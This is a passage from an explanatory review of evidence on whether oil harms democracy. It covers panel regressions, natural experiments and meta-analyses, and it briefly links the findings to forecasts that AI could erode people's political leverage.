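The estimates were φ = −0.087, β = +0.055 and δ = −0.020. The last is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so leave it out and suppose that a country's oil income rises by $1,000 per person and stays there. After a year, its score is 0.055 points higher than it would otherwise have been. Each further year adds another 0.055 but also removes 8.7% of the gain so far, because φ pulls the score back towards its long-run level. (This pull is the "error correction" in the name.) The gain stops growing when the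 two amounts are equal:

0.087 × gain = 0.055, so gain = 0.63 points

About half of that arrives within eight years.

Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse, and that many of their results suggested a "resource blessing". The positive coefficient is statistically significant, but the effect it implies is negligible. A permanent increase of $1,000 per person in annual oil income would raise a country's democracy score by less than one point out of 100.

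They also tested whether democracy and the resource share of state revenue are cointegrated, meaning that the two can drift from a fixed long-run relationship for a while but keep returning to it. They found no such relationship and took this to rule out the curse, which predicts that more reliance on resources goes with less democracy in the long run.

### The reply from Andersen and Ross

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. One of their objections is that the tests on individual countries, which take up about half of Haber and Menaldo's article, have no control group. Patients taking a new drug might feel slightly better after a month, but the drug could still be harmful if similar patients without it recovered completely.

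Oil countries became more democratic on average after the mid-1970s, but other countries did so faster, and the gap between the two groups widened from about 1980. The oil countries' progress therefore doesn't rule out a resource curse. To know what oil did, we need to know how the same countries would have changed without it, and we can't learn that from a graph of Venezuela's oil income and democracy score.

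This objection is valid for the country graphs but not for the whole article. The error correction model includes year constants, so it already compares each country's changes with those elsewhere. Haber and Menaldo also ran regressions on the gap between each oil country's score and the average score of countries in its region that had little resource income, using those countries as a control group.

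The other objection does apply to the main regression. Using a single coefficient for 1800 to 2006 assumes that oil had the same political effect throughout, but countries produced hardly any oil for most of that time. In 1918, Mexico became the first country to produce $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars. Only four countries produced that much in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised much of the industry. Andersen and Ross expected to find an effect only after these nationalisations.

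They first compared how often autocracies became democracies, without any regression. The table gives the percentage that did so in an average year.

| Years | Oil income under $100 per person | Over $100 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Until 1980, oil made no difference to how often autocracies became democracies. After that, autocracies without significant oil democratised more than twice as often as oil producers and about five times as often as the largest producers. At these yearly rates, an autocracy's chance of democratising at least once over the full 22 years of the later period would have been 56% without significant oil, 29% with over $100 of oil per person and 15% with over $500.

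The rate of democratisation among oil producers fell only slightly between the two periods, from 1.74% to 1.56%. Almost all of the gap between them and other autocracies arose because the other autocracies democratised much more often than before. If oil caused the gap, it did so by keeping producers out of a wave of democratisation, and there is little sign that it made them more resistant to democratising than they had been.

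These too are raw comparisons between different kinds of country, so the Danish problem applies. Andersen and Ross plotted the average score of eleven countries that were significant producers in 1960 and remained so. Six of them lie on the Persian Gulf, and another two, the United States and Canada, already had top scores. The average could therefore hardly rise unless the Gulf monarchies, Iran or Iraq became more democratic, and they may have had other reasons not to.

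### A break at 1980

Andersen and Ross went back to Haber and Menaldo's error correction model, which accounts for lasting differences between countries by giving each country its own constant. The main term they added is an interaction that multiplies oil income by 0 for years up to 1980 and by 1 afterwards, so that oil can have a different effect in each period.

The interaction's coefficient was −0.147, with a standard error of 0.052. The coefficient on oil itself had been +0.055 in the original model and was now +0.048. It applies to the years up to 1980, and the effect for later years is the sum of the two:

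0.048 − 0.147 = −0.099

So the sign reverses, but the standard error of that sum is 0.062, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. With a break at 1980, the data show that the effect of oil changed, but not that oil had become harmful.

Andersen and Ross then moved the break to other years and also measured changes in democracy over five years instead of one. The table gives the net effect of oil after each break, in points per $1,000 of oil income per person. Estimates in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level.

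| Last year before the break | Effect over one year | Effect over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 0.036 | −0.089 |
| 1978 | 0.038 | −0.157 |
| 1980 | −0.099 | −0.486 |
| 1982 | **−0.214** | **−1.093** |
| 1984 | **−0.292** | **−1.453** |
| 1986 | **−0.273** | **−1.284** |
| 1988 | **−0.245** | **−1.042** |
| 1990 | **−0.183** | **−0.893** |

Every break year from 1982 to 1990 gives a significant negative effect, so the finding doesn't depend on choosing one particular year. It also holds with the fixed effects that made oil insignificant in Ross's footnote. This is the best evidence in the exchange that the relationship between oil and democracy changed.

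The timing fits the explanation less well. Seizures of oil companies' assets peaked between 1973 and 1976, but placing the break at 1976 or 1978 gives slightly positive one-year effects. Andersen and Ross reply that governments often took five or ten years to gain control of the money, and that it mattered most when the democratic wave of the 1980s and 1990s arrived. Both points are reasonable, but they leave no theoretical basis for picking a particular year, and choosing the one with the largest effect would probably exaggerate the harm.

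Something else may have made oil states and other states diverge in those years. Andersen and Ross find it hard to think of another cause, but the collapse of Soviet power is an obvious candidate. It freed a group of Eastern European countries that mostly had little oil, and did nothing comparable for the Gulf states. Country constants can't remove its effect because it happened partway through the period. The control for democracy in each region should capture some of the effect, though perhaps not all.

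Andersen and Ross prefer the five-year estimates because political institutions change slowly. Most oil states also have savings funds that keep spending steady when revenue jumps or falls, so a good or bad year for oil may have no political effect until much later. The five-year effects in the table are around five times as large as the one-year effects, mostly because they add up five years of change. If we extend the one-year estimate for the 1984 break over five years, applying the same 8.7% correction each year, the total is about −1.23 points. The direct five-year estimate of the harm is only a little larger, at −1.45 points.

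Andersen and Ross also repeated the test with the share of state revenue that comes from resources. The coefficient was +0.047 up to 1980 and fell by 0.057 afterwards, to a net effect of −0.010 points a year for each percentage point of revenue. The sign again reverses, but this result comes from only 18 countries, and they give it less weight.

They argue that their account predicts the lack of cointegration. If the political effect of oil changed in the 1970s, there is no reason to expect one fixed relationship to hold over two centuries.

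### How large the effect is

Andersen and Ross switched to a simpler model to judge the size of the effect. It predicts the level of democracy from its level five years earlier, oil income, and the same controls and constants. A one-standard-deviation rise in oil income lowers the Polity score over five years by 1 point out of 100 with a break at 1980, and by 4.7 points with a break at 1984. That rise is $2,618 per person per year, more than the average income in many poor countries.

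If the extra oil income lasts, the effect builds up. In the version with the 1980 break, 59.5% of any difference in democracy carries over to the next five-year period, so the total approaches

1 ÷ (1 − 0.595) = 2.5 points

(Andersen and Ross give 0.6 for the long run, but in this model a lasting effect can't be smaller than the initial one.) If the carry-over is about the same with a 1984 break, 4.7 points would grow to nearly 12. Moving the break by four years would therefore turn an effect that few people would notice into one that might matter a good deal.

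Oil also explains little of the overall variation in democracy. With 1984, the most favourable break year, adding oil to the model explains another 0.34% of the variation within countries since 1945. Most of the observations in the model come from years before the break or from countries without much oil, where the theory predicts no effect. Among oil producers after 1984, Andersen and Ross estimate that the figure is about 3%, or 4.5% if oil affects only the autocracies.

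A small average effect can come from larger changes in a few countries. The original Polity scale runs from −10 to 10, so its smallest step is worth 5 points on the 100-point scale, and no country can fall by just 1 point. An average loss of 1 point could mean that one country in five drops by a single step. It could also mean that one country in fifty remains a dictatorship with a score of 20 when it would otherwise have become a democracy with a score of 70. Most people would care much more about the second case, but a regression on the average score can't distinguish it from the first.

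### Autocracies that last and democracies that break down

"Oil harms democracy" can mean that oil helps autocracies survive or that it brings democracies down. A regression on a single democracy score combines the two effects. If oil affects only autocracies, including democracies in the sample makes the average effect smaller. Andersen and Ross estimate that about two-thirds of oil-rich countries are authoritarian, so an average effect of −1 point could come from an effect of −1.5 in the autocracies and none in the rest.

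Wiens, Poast and Clark argue in *The Political Resource Curse* that the usual theories predict this. A ruler with oil money can head off demands for reform by avoiding taxes, buying support or paying for repression. Where voters and courts already control the government, the money arrives too late to stop those controls from developing. On this view, the curse explains why autocracies persist, but not how countries become autocracies. It also needn't lower any country's democracy score, since a dictatorship that would otherwise have democratised may keep the same score for decades.

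They therefore replaced the score with a yes-or-no classification of each country as a democracy or an autocracy. Their data cover 166 countries between 1816 and 2006, with 121 changes from autocracy to democracy and 72 in the other direction. They used a logit model, which estimates the odds of being a democracy in the following year. Leaving out the controls, the oil part of it is

log-odds = −6.56 × oil share + 5.94 × oil share × democracy now

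The oil share is oil income divided by GDP, and "democracy now" is 1 for a democracy and 0 for an autocracy. For an autocracy, only the first term counts. Raising oil from 0 to 10% of GDP changes the log-odds by −0.656, which roughly halves the odds that the country is a democracy the next year. For a democracy, the two terms nearly cancel, leaving a combined coefficient of −0.62. The same rise in oil reduces the odds of remaining a democracy by about 6%. Wiens and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on democratic survival.

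Their example is a country like Egypt, with resource income at about 5% of GDP. If it starts with a 5% chance of democratising in a given year, doubling its resource income as a share of GDP reduces that chance to 3.8%. They report much larger effects after ten years, but these deserve less weight because they rely on the assumption that a change in the odds fades gradually over the following years. In the model they estimated, the past matters mainly through whether the country was a democracy the year before, rather than how likely it was to be one.

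Fixed effects would have been a poor choice here because a logit with fixed effects can use only countries that switched between autocracy and democracy at least once. In this sample, 58 countries were always autocracies and 25 were always democracies, so half the sample would drop out. The excluded countries would include Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar, the kind of countries that rentier theory was developed to explain. If oil stops autocracies from changing, dropping every autocracy that never changed removes most of the evidence for that effect.

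Wiens and colleagues used random effects instead. A random-effects model keeps every country but assumes that the lasting differences between countries are unrelated to how much oil they have, an assumption Haber and Menaldo reject. Wiens and colleagues ran a standard test of this assumption and found no evidence against it. But their model estimated the lasting differences to be almost exactly zero, so in practice it treats all autocracies with the same income, growth, civil-war record and recent political history as interchangeable. They report that the result holds when they control for the Middle East, which helps, but it still does less than Andersen and Ross's regression to rule out the possibility that Saudi Arabia would have been an autocracy without oil.

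The two studies also have different results for the years before about 1980. Andersen and Ross found harm only after that point, whereas Wiens and colleagues report similar results before and after 1979. One possible reason is that Wiens and colleagues measured oil income as a share of GDP rather than per person. This measure has the same denominator problem as the growth regressions, and their control for income only partly solves it. Another possible reason is that they did not use fixed effects, so their result for the earlier period may come from long-standing differences between countries.

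The finding about democracies comes from data in which the most resource-dependent democracy was Norway, whose resource income averaged 7.3% of GDP. The data include no democracy that relied on resources as heavily as Kuwait does, so the estimate for such a country is an extrapolation. We can't tell whether heavily dependent democracies are missing because oil destroyed them or prevented them from forming, or because most of the world's large deposits happen to be elsewhere.

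Some other studies that Wiens and colleagues cite disagree with them. Kevin Morrison and Benjamin Smith each found that resource wealth stabilises democracies as well as autocracies, but they counted any three-point change in the Polity score as a transition, even though many such changes happen within one type of government. In his 2012 book, Ross found that after 1980 oil also made democracies more likely to fail, but only if they were poor. He found no effect on how long oil-rich autocracies in Latin America survived. So there is fairly wide agreement that oil helps autocracies last, at least outside Latin America, but very little agreement about its effect on democracies.

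This is a problem for the AI forecasts, because much of what Drago and Laine predict is that people will lose political leverage they now have. In a democracy, that would mean breakdown or decay, and the oil evidence is weakest for that outcome. The evidence that autocrats with oil keep power longer is stronger, but it is more relevant to countries where ordinary people already have little say.

### What remains in dispute

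Researchers have since studied countries whose oil production is falling. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross 2022) reports the result that rentier theory predicts. This evidence is useful because most earlier data came from countries that found oil and went on producing it. A field may run dry whatever the government does, but war, sanctions and mismanagement can also reduce output, and these have political effects of their own.

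Menaldo continued to reject the resource curse in *The Institutions Curse* (2016). He argues that developing countries with bad institutions fall back on natural resources because they have failed to build modern, diversified economies, and that people then blame the resources for problems the institutions caused. Brunnschweiler and Bulte had made a similar argument about growth. Menaldo also argues that resources can strengthen weak states and even help them become democratic.

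Menaldo's account explains well why Ross's original comparison would show a link between oil and autocracy even if oil had no effect. It explains the break in the 1980s less convincingly. If a country's institutions were equally weak before and after the break, the country constant already accounts for them. Weak institutions could still explain the break if they began to matter more once other autocracies were democratising, but Menaldo would then need to show that the institutions, and not the oil money that came with them, caused the change.

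Smith and Waldner take a middle position, suggesting that the political curse may exist only in certain periods or places. They point out that the United States and Canada remained democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialise, and that oil revenue arguably sustained democracy in Venezuela for decades.

Counting studies won't settle the matter either, because many of them are far from independent. Ross writes in *Politics of the resource curse* that most published studies report evidence consistent with some version of the curse and only a handful call it an illusion, but many of these studies use the same Polity scores and much of the same oil data. Ross's 2001 regression also left out about 40% of the possible observations for lack of data, and the missing ones were not a random selection.

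The positive coefficient for the years before 1980 is still unexplained. Andersen and Ross doubt that oil made countries more democratic then. They think the influence may have run the other way, because rich democracies invest much more in extracting their oil and minerals. Country fixed effects don't remove this bias, since investment rises and falls over time. The same bias could make oil look less harmful than it is in the estimates after 1980. Or autocrats short of money might have pumped more oil to stay in power, which would make oil look more harmful than it is. Longer data series don't show which of these happened, because in every year a country's oil production depended partly on who governed it.

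## Discoveries, price shocks and windfalls as natural experiments

A country's oil revenue is the amount it produces multiplied by the price. Governments influence production, but few can move the world price, and none chose how much oil lies under its territory. Researchers have tried to use such outside influences as natural experiments, meaning changes that hit some places harder than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. The best-known attempts use the size of oil discoveries, damage from distant natural disasters, swings in the world oil price, and grants that Brazil's federal government pays to towns by formula. The results conflict on whether extra income helps or harms democracy.

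### How much oil a country finds

In *More Oil, Less Democracy*, Tsui (2011) used the dates and sizes of oil discoveries around the world to test whether countries that found more oil were further below their expected level of democracy three decades later. Countries usually make their major finds within a few years of each other. Many Middle Eastern states made theirs before 1950, and Norway's discoveries peaked in 1979. Discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, lowered a country's democracy score by almost 20 points out of 100. In a summary from the same year, Tsui put the effect at about 15 points in countries that were not democracies, and at nearly twice that after allowing for the quality of the oil and the cost of extracting it. This is a large effect, since Jordan's score was only about 30 points above Saudi Arabia's. Tsui found essentially no effect in democracies.

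But few countries have nearly as much oil as Iraq. If the harm is proportional to the size of the find, the harm to an autocracy from finding 10 billion barrels would be between 1.5 and 3 points.

The harm was greater where the oil was high-quality and cheap to extract. We should expect this if rent causes the harm, because cheap oil leaves more money after costs. But many of the largest cheap fields are around the Persian Gulf, so something else about the Gulf could produce the same pattern. The estimates also became less precise when Tsui measured discoveries per person. He suggests that politicians may care about total oil wealth rather than wealth per person. That is possible, but most of the panel studies measured oil income per person, so his result doesn't simply confirm theirs.

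Discoveries, like known reserves, are only partly random, because they depend on who has searched and how hard. Van der Ploeg notes that American miners' property rights became more formal as their mines became more valuable, and that firmer rights then attracted more investment. So good institutions lead to discoveries, which can in turn improve institutions.

If explorers prefer countries with secure property rights and elected governments, they will find more oil in places that are already democratic or becoming so. Tsui's estimate would then understate the harm oil does. It could instead overstate the harm if autocrats sign away drilling rights faster. Once a company has decided to drill, how much oil it finds depends more on chance than the decision did. Tsui used the timing of discoveries as well as their size, so only part of the variation behind his estimate is close to random.

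A discovery can also affect politics before any oil flows. Brollo and colleagues describe a household survey by Pedro Vicente in São Tomé and Príncipe, where perceived corruption rose significantly after an oil announcement, compared with Cape Verde, another island state. São Tomé had not yet produced any oil commercially. The economists James Cust and David Mihalyi use the term "presource curse" for harm that comes from expectations before production starts. Researchers can capture this harm by using discovery dates. If they measured oil by production or income, they would count the years before production as years without oil and miss it.

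### Disasters on the other side of the world

A hurricane that wrecks oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico can raise the world oil price, which increases Saudi Arabia's income without affecting Saudi politics in any other obvious way. Ramsay (2011) built an instrumental variable on this idea in *Revisiting the Resource Curse*. For each of 48 oil-producing countries and each year from 1968 to 2002, he added up the damage that earthquakes, mudslides, windstorms, volcanoes and sea surges did to oil producers in other regions. He left out disasters in the country's own region because they can send refugees across borders or lead governments to call out the army.

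Controlling for average income, the instrumental-variable coefficient on the logarithm of oil income per person was −0.356, with democracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary regression gave −0.111. Doubling a country's oil income would therefore lower its democracy score by

0.356 × log(2) = 0.25, or 25 points out of 100

Ramsay writes that a 3% rise in oil income lowers the Polity score by 2 points, but this coefficient implies about 0.2 points on the original Polity scale. An effect of 25 points is hard to believe. The oil price more than doubled between 1998 and 2000, when Nigeria ended military rule and Mexico's ruling party lost the presidency for the first time in 71 years.

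One warning sign is that the instrument depends on the biggest producers. Without the top five, it becomes weak, and the estimate is no longer significant at the 5% level. There is a more basic problem in how the regression treats prices. Ramsay calculated oil income from a single world price, so

log(oil income per person) = log(price) + log(production) − log(population)

The regressions also give each year its own constant. The oil price in a given year is the same for every country, so those constants absorb it completely. The remaining differences in oil income are differences in production per person, and a hurricane's effect on the world price can't explain those.

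The instrument still predicts oil income, but probably for another reason. It measures disaster damage outside a country's own region, so in any one year it is low for countries in the regions that were hit and high for everyone else. Storms and earthquakes do most of their recorded damage in the Americas and Asia, so producers in the Middle East and Africa will tend to have high values year after year, and some of them produce a great deal of oil per person. Because the regression has no country fixed effects, the estimate then comes largely from comparing regions. Ramsay's result survives controls for latitude, colonial history, OPEC membership and sub-Saharan Africa, which reduces this concern, but he doesn't report a control for the Middle East as a whole.

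Ramsay also concludes that price booms rather than oil wealth itself harm democracy, because oil income still predicts less democracy after controlling for production and reserves. But by the same equation, once year and production are held constant, only population can still change oil income per person, so the test can't separate the effect of booms from that of wealth. The idea behind the instrument is good, but these estimates add little to the case that oil harms democracy.

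### The world price and each country's exposure to it

Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei (2012), in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, avoided this problem by giving each country a different exposure to the same price. Their measure is

shock = (net oil exports ÷ GDP) × change in log(price)

A rise in the oil price is a large positive shock for a major exporter, close to zero for a country that trades little oil, and negative for an importer. Year fixed effects can't absorb this shock because it differs between countries. In a regression on 4,782 yearly observations from 1960 to 2007, with country and year fixed effects, exporters became more democratic after prices rose.

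Estimates by Brückner and colleagues imply that a doubling of the oil price would raise the democracy score of a country whose net oil exports are 18% of GDP, the highest share in their data. The score, out of 100, would be about 1 point higher in the first year and about 3 points higher after ten years. They attribute this to income. In their data, an extra percentage point of economic growth from higher oil prices raised the score by about 0.2 points and an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy by about 0.4 percentage points. They also report a long-run gain of around 2 points, but in their model this requires growth to be a percentage point higher every year. A single rise in income would have a much smaller effect.

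The positive sign is fairly robust. It holds when the sample excludes countries that produce or consume more than 1% of the world's oil, whose politics might move the price. It also holds among net exporters alone, though the estimate is less precise. The estimates for the years before and after 1987 are almost identical, so they don't show the change that Andersen and Ross found in the 1980s.

However, there is only one world oil price, and it had only a few very large swings in those decades. The regression counts anything else that affected exporters differently at those times as an effect of oil. Country fixed effects also remove each country's average trend, so the result is about what happens to existing producers when the price changes. It doesn't tell us whether they would have been more democratic without oil.

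The direction of the effect is better established than the explanation that it works through income. That explanation assumes that oil prices affect politics only through GDP, whereas in rentier theory the revenue that goes straight to the government plays a special role. Brückner and colleagues tested this assumption and found no effect of oil prices beyond their effect through GDP, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

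### Grants to Brazilian towns

Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Resource Curse* (also the title of a paper by Wiens and colleagues), studied federal grants to Brazilian towns rather than oil money. Towns with fewer than about 50,000 people raise only 6% of their revenue from local taxes. Their largest source of revenue, at 40%, is a federal grant that rises in steps with population, at 10,189 people, 13,585 and so on. A town just above a step is entitled to noticeably more money than a town in the same state just below it, although the two should otherwise be much alike. Comparing places on either side of such a cut-off is called a regression discontinuity design.

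Some towns did not receive the amount the formula prescribed, so Brollo and colleagues used the prescribed amount as an instrument for the actual one. They took population estimates from the national statistics institute because officials might have manipulated the figures used to pay the grants, and they found no suspicious cluster of towns just above the formula's population thresholds.

To measure corruption, they used federal audits of 1,202 town governments, which a public lottery had selected. The June 2012 version of the paper reports what happened when a town's grant was 10% larger:

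| Outcome | Average | Change with a 10% larger grant |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors find any violation, including ones that may be bad administration | 79% | +4.7 percentage points |
| Auditors find a severe violation | 46% | +7.3 percentage points |
| Share of the mayor's opponents with a college degree | 44% | −2.7 percentage points |
| Mayor wins re-election, among those who run again | 59% | +4 percentage points |

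Their explanation is that voters see the services a mayor provides but not the money a mayor steals. Stealing 1 million reais from a budget of 10 million cuts services by 10%, which makes the mayor look incompetent. Stealing the same amount from a budget of 20 million cuts them by only 5%, which voters may not notice. A larger budget therefore makes stealing safer. It also makes office more attractive to people who mainly want to steal, so the mayor faces weaker opponents.

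The audits offer a way to check this explanation, because the lottery meant that some towns learned about their mayor's corruption before an election and others only afterwards. Voters who learned in time punished corrupt mayors less in towns just above a step than in towns just below one, as the explanation predicts.

Of the four designs, this one comes closest to a real experiment, but its setting is the least like an oil state. A mayor has no army, can't cancel an election, and has to accept federal auditors. The estimates also apply only to towns that were near the steps and whose grants followed the formula. Brollo and colleagues cite work by Stephan Litschig, who found that larger grants in the 1980s also had benefits, raising spending on schools and improving literacy.

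The results from Brazil are compatible with Tsui's finding that oil does not affect democracies. Tsui measured national democracy scores, and a country whose officials steal more and win more often can keep a high score as long as its elections are free. The Brazilian outcomes may be more relevant to a forecast about people losing influence in existing democracies.

### Temporary and permanent windfalls

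These studies can reach different results and all be correct, because they measure the effects of different events. A large discovery can turn a country into an oil state for generations. A price rise changes how much an existing oil state earns. A grant to a town changes what its mayor can get away with, but not the national constitution.

How long the money lasts may also matter. At an interest rate of 5%, a field that will bring in $1 billion a year indefinitely is worth $20 billion today, while a price spike that brings in an extra $1 billion for one year is worth only $1 billion, so the field gives a ruler a much stronger reason to hold on to power. Tsui similarly argues that oil-rich dictators oppose democracy because they have more to lose.

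Citizens' incentives also depend on timing. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson theorize that people are more likely to challenge a ruler when times are briefly bad. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (2011) tests this theory, assuming that what people give up by challenging a ruler is proportional to their income. A farmer who joins a protest during a drought, for example, loses little by leaving the fields. An earlier version by Brückner and Ciccone (2008) used poor rainfall in sub-Saharan Africa as a source of temporary income losses. After a temporary 10% drop in income, democracy scores rose by 9 points and the probability of a transition to democracy rose by 13 percentage points.

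By the same logic, a short boom should protect an autocrat. Lasting prosperity could weaken him if richer and better-educated citizens demand more say, as the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1959. Brückner and colleagues think their oil result reflects lasting prosperity. Oil prices from 1960 to 2007 showed no clear tendency to return to an earlier level, and about two-thirds of a price rise's effect on income remained after ten years. But rulers and citizens could not have known at the time whether a boom would last, and they may have acted on a wrong guess.

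This distinction can explain how a discovery might harm democracy over thirty years while a price rise helps it over ten. It does not explain why Ramsay's estimate has the opposite sign to that of Brückner and colleagues, since both are meant to measure the effect of prices.

### When production declines

If oil harms democracy, countries should become more democratic as their oil production declines. Andersen and colleagues studied 36 countries whose oil and gas production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. They tracked each country's score on the Varieties of Democracy project's index of electoral democracy from ten years before its peak to twenty years after, and compared it with the scores of the other producers in the sample.

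Before the peak, democracy scores followed the average trend. They then rose, and 15 years after the peak they were about 9 points out of 100 above that trend. The gain was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980 and about 8 points (not statistically significant) for those that peaked earlier. Government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of GDP over ten years, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. Repression did not increase. These results fit the idea that rulers were running short of money to buy support.

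Andersen and colleagues link the weaker early result to the nationalisations of the 1970s. Another, simpler explanation is that falling production did not always mean falling income. Libya's production per person peaked in 1970 and Saudi Arabia's in 1974, but prices rose so much that both countries earned far more from oil in 1980 than in those peak years.

Other events may have contributed to the later result. Hungary had one of the largest gains, and the obvious reason it democratised is the end of communist rule. The sample also includes Romania and Albania, which were also formerly communist. Andersen and colleagues show that removing any one country changes little, and that the result holds without 13 countries where a coup, war or other event occurred close to the time of the peak, but neither check removes Hungary, Romania and Albania together.

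After a country passes its oil peak, the harm appears to stop growing but not to reverse. Andersen and colleagues also compared the producers with 106 countries that had no oil. Producers that peaked after 1980 had been falling steadily further behind those countries before the peak. They then stopped falling behind, but did not catch up over the next twenty years. The gains of 9 and 13 points are relative to other oil producers, so they don't mean that the original harm went away. Twenty years may be too short to see a recovery, since a country past its peak may still have a lot of oil, and an army or ruling party built with oil money can outlast the boom.

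This study is hard to reconcile with the one on world prices. Declining production, which reduces oil states' income, seems to make them more democratic, but so does a rising price, which increases it. The difference between temporary and permanent windfalls can't explain this, because both changes tend to last. Both results also rest on few events, a handful of large price swings in the price study and 36 production peaks in this one.

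## What the estimates show when pooled

Researchers can combine these conflicting estimates in a meta-analysis. They collect all the estimates of an effect that they can find, convert them to a common scale and average them, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. They can also test whether studies that used different methods tended to reach different results.

The average will be misleading if the published estimates aren't a fair sample of those that researchers obtained. This problem, called publication bias, can arise if journals prefer striking results or researchers don't write up results that contradict what everyone expects. Suppose ten studies estimate how much a large resource sector changes a country's growth, in percentage points a year, and the true effect is zero. Everyone expects a curse, so nobody publishes a positive estimate.

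| Invented studies | Standard error | All results | Published results | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five large ones | 0.2 | −0.4, −0.2, 0, +0.2, +0.4 | −0.4, −0.2, 0 | −0.2 |
| Five small ones | 0.8 | −1.6, −0.8, 0, +0.8, +1.6 | −1.6, −0.8, 0 | −0.8 |

The six published results average −0.5, which looks like a serious curse. But the small studies report much more harm than the large ones, when they should only be more scattered. The line through the two published averages is

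estimate = 0 − 1 × standard error

The negative slope suggests that positive results are missing. The constant is the estimate we would expect from a study with no sampling error, and here it matches the true effect of zero. Meta-analysts call this a funnel asymmetry test because a plot of estimates against their precision should form a symmetrical funnel.

The test can indicate publication bias where there is none. If small studies use different methods from large ones, and those methods give more negative results, the slope will be negative even when researchers publish everything. This could easily happen with the resource curse, because a cross-section has at most one observation per country and a panel can have thousands.

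### Growth

*Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) pooled 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40% found a negative effect, 40% found no effect and 20% found a positive one. If resources had no effect and every method were sound, only about 5% of estimates would be statistically significant in either direction, so chance alone can't explain the disagreement. Havranek and colleagues concluded that support for the curse was weak once they allowed for publication bias and differences in method. Results varied especially with whether a study controlled for institutional quality, whether it controlled for investment, which resources it covered, and whether it measured dependence or abundance.

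Their working paper of the same title, Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2015), covered 402 estimates from 33 studies. Since the studies used different units, they converted each estimate to a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely resources and growth move together after accounting for the controls:

partial correlation = t ÷ √(t² + degrees of freedom)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are the number of observations minus the number of coefficients in the regression. The average partial correlation was −0.066. Squaring it gives 0.004, so resources would account for about 0.4% of the variation in growth that the controls don't explain.

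A typical regression in the sample had about 84 degrees of freedom. With that many, a partial correlation of −0.066 gives a t of −0.6, while statistical significance requires about −2. Reaching −2 would take more than 900 observations, but there are only about 200 countries. If the true link were this weak everywhere, a cross-section would almost never detect it. Most of the significant results must therefore reflect differences in method or real differences between countries.

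Even the sign of the average is uncertain. Weighting the estimates by their precision changed it to +0.023. Havranek and colleagues then ran the funnel test four ways. Two versions showed signs of missing positive results and gave corrected averages of +0.15 and +0.17. The other two showed no significant bias, and one of them gave a corrected average of −0.29. Once the researchers accounted for study design, they found no evidence of publication bias, so the lopsided funnel probably came from differences in method.

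Oil did less harm to growth than other resources. Estimates for oil alone were about 0.2 higher than the rest in all four of the fuller models, and this was the only study characteristic significant at the 5% level in all four. Studies that let the effect of resources vary with institutions also gave higher estimates, but the difference was significant in only two models.

Studies that controlled for investment gave more negative estimates. Havranek and colleagues take this as some support for the theory that resources slow growth by crowding out investment. But if that theory were right, holding investment constant should remove the harm and make the estimates less negative. Perhaps resource booms bring investment, such as rigs and pipelines, which offsets harm from something else.

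A larger meta-analysis, *The Paradox of Plenty* (2017), pooled 1,419 estimates from 69 studies. It reports a "soft" curse that affects only developing countries and disappears where institutions are best. This is compatible with an average effect close to zero, since including rich countries in the average can hide a small loss in developing ones.

Researchers can also pool different regressions on the same data through model averaging, which runs many regressions with different combinations of control variables and gives more weight to those the data support better. This guards against a researcher choosing the controls that produce a striking result. *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials* (Viguié, 2026) applied model averaging to minerals needed for the energy transition, using production data from 1970 to 2019, and found no robust effect on growth in comparisons between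 countries. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes an analysis by Arin and Braunfels that found a robust positive effect of oil revenue on growth, mostly where institutions were good. But averaging over controls can't correct a problem that affects every regression, such as growth raising oil production.

### Conflict and democracy

An average near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. PoliSciData's *Resource Curse Revisited* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, who pooled 46 natural experiments on commodity prices and armed conflict. On average, price changes had no effect on conflict, but higher prices for labour-intensive farm goods reduced it and higher oil prices increased it. The usual explanation is that a higher coffee price raises wages, so farm workers have more to lose by joining a militia. Oil employs few people,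 so a higher price mainly raises the value of controlling it.

The pooled result is less favourable to oil for democracy than for growth. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined 29 studies and found a "nontrivial negative association" between oil and democracy worldwide. The association varied notably between regions. It also depended more on a country's wider economic and political institutions than on its previous type of regime.

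The pooled estimate is evidence that the negative link doesn't come from one or two unusual papers. It is weaker evidence that oil causes autocracy, because a meta-analysis also averages the biases of its studies. If most of them in effect compare Saudi Arabia with Denmark, so does the pooled estimate. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, write that there is still no consensus on whether a political curse exists, though they see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

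### Countries that don't report their data

Some of the disagreement comes from missing data. Each row in a panel is one country in one year, and most researchers drop any row with a missing value. If a regression uses ten variables and each has an 8% chance of being missing, independently of the others, this removes about 57% of the rows.

Dictatorships publish less economic data than democracies, so dropping rows with missing values leaves a sample with too many democracies. The curse will look weaker than it is if the missing dictatorships have a lot of oil, and stronger if they have little.

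*The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (Lall, 2017) re-estimated seven studies of oil and politics after filling in their missing data. On average, 23% of the values in their datasets were missing, compared with 14% in 114 other recent datasets from comparative politics. The original studies had dropped rows with missing values, which removed 42% of the usable observations and excluded almost a quarter of the countries entirely.

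Lall used multiple imputation, which fills each blank several times with different plausible values, predicted from the rest of the data. The researcher runs the regression on each completed dataset and averages the coefficients. The uncertainty comes from

total variance = average variance within datasets + (1 + 1/m) × variance between datasets

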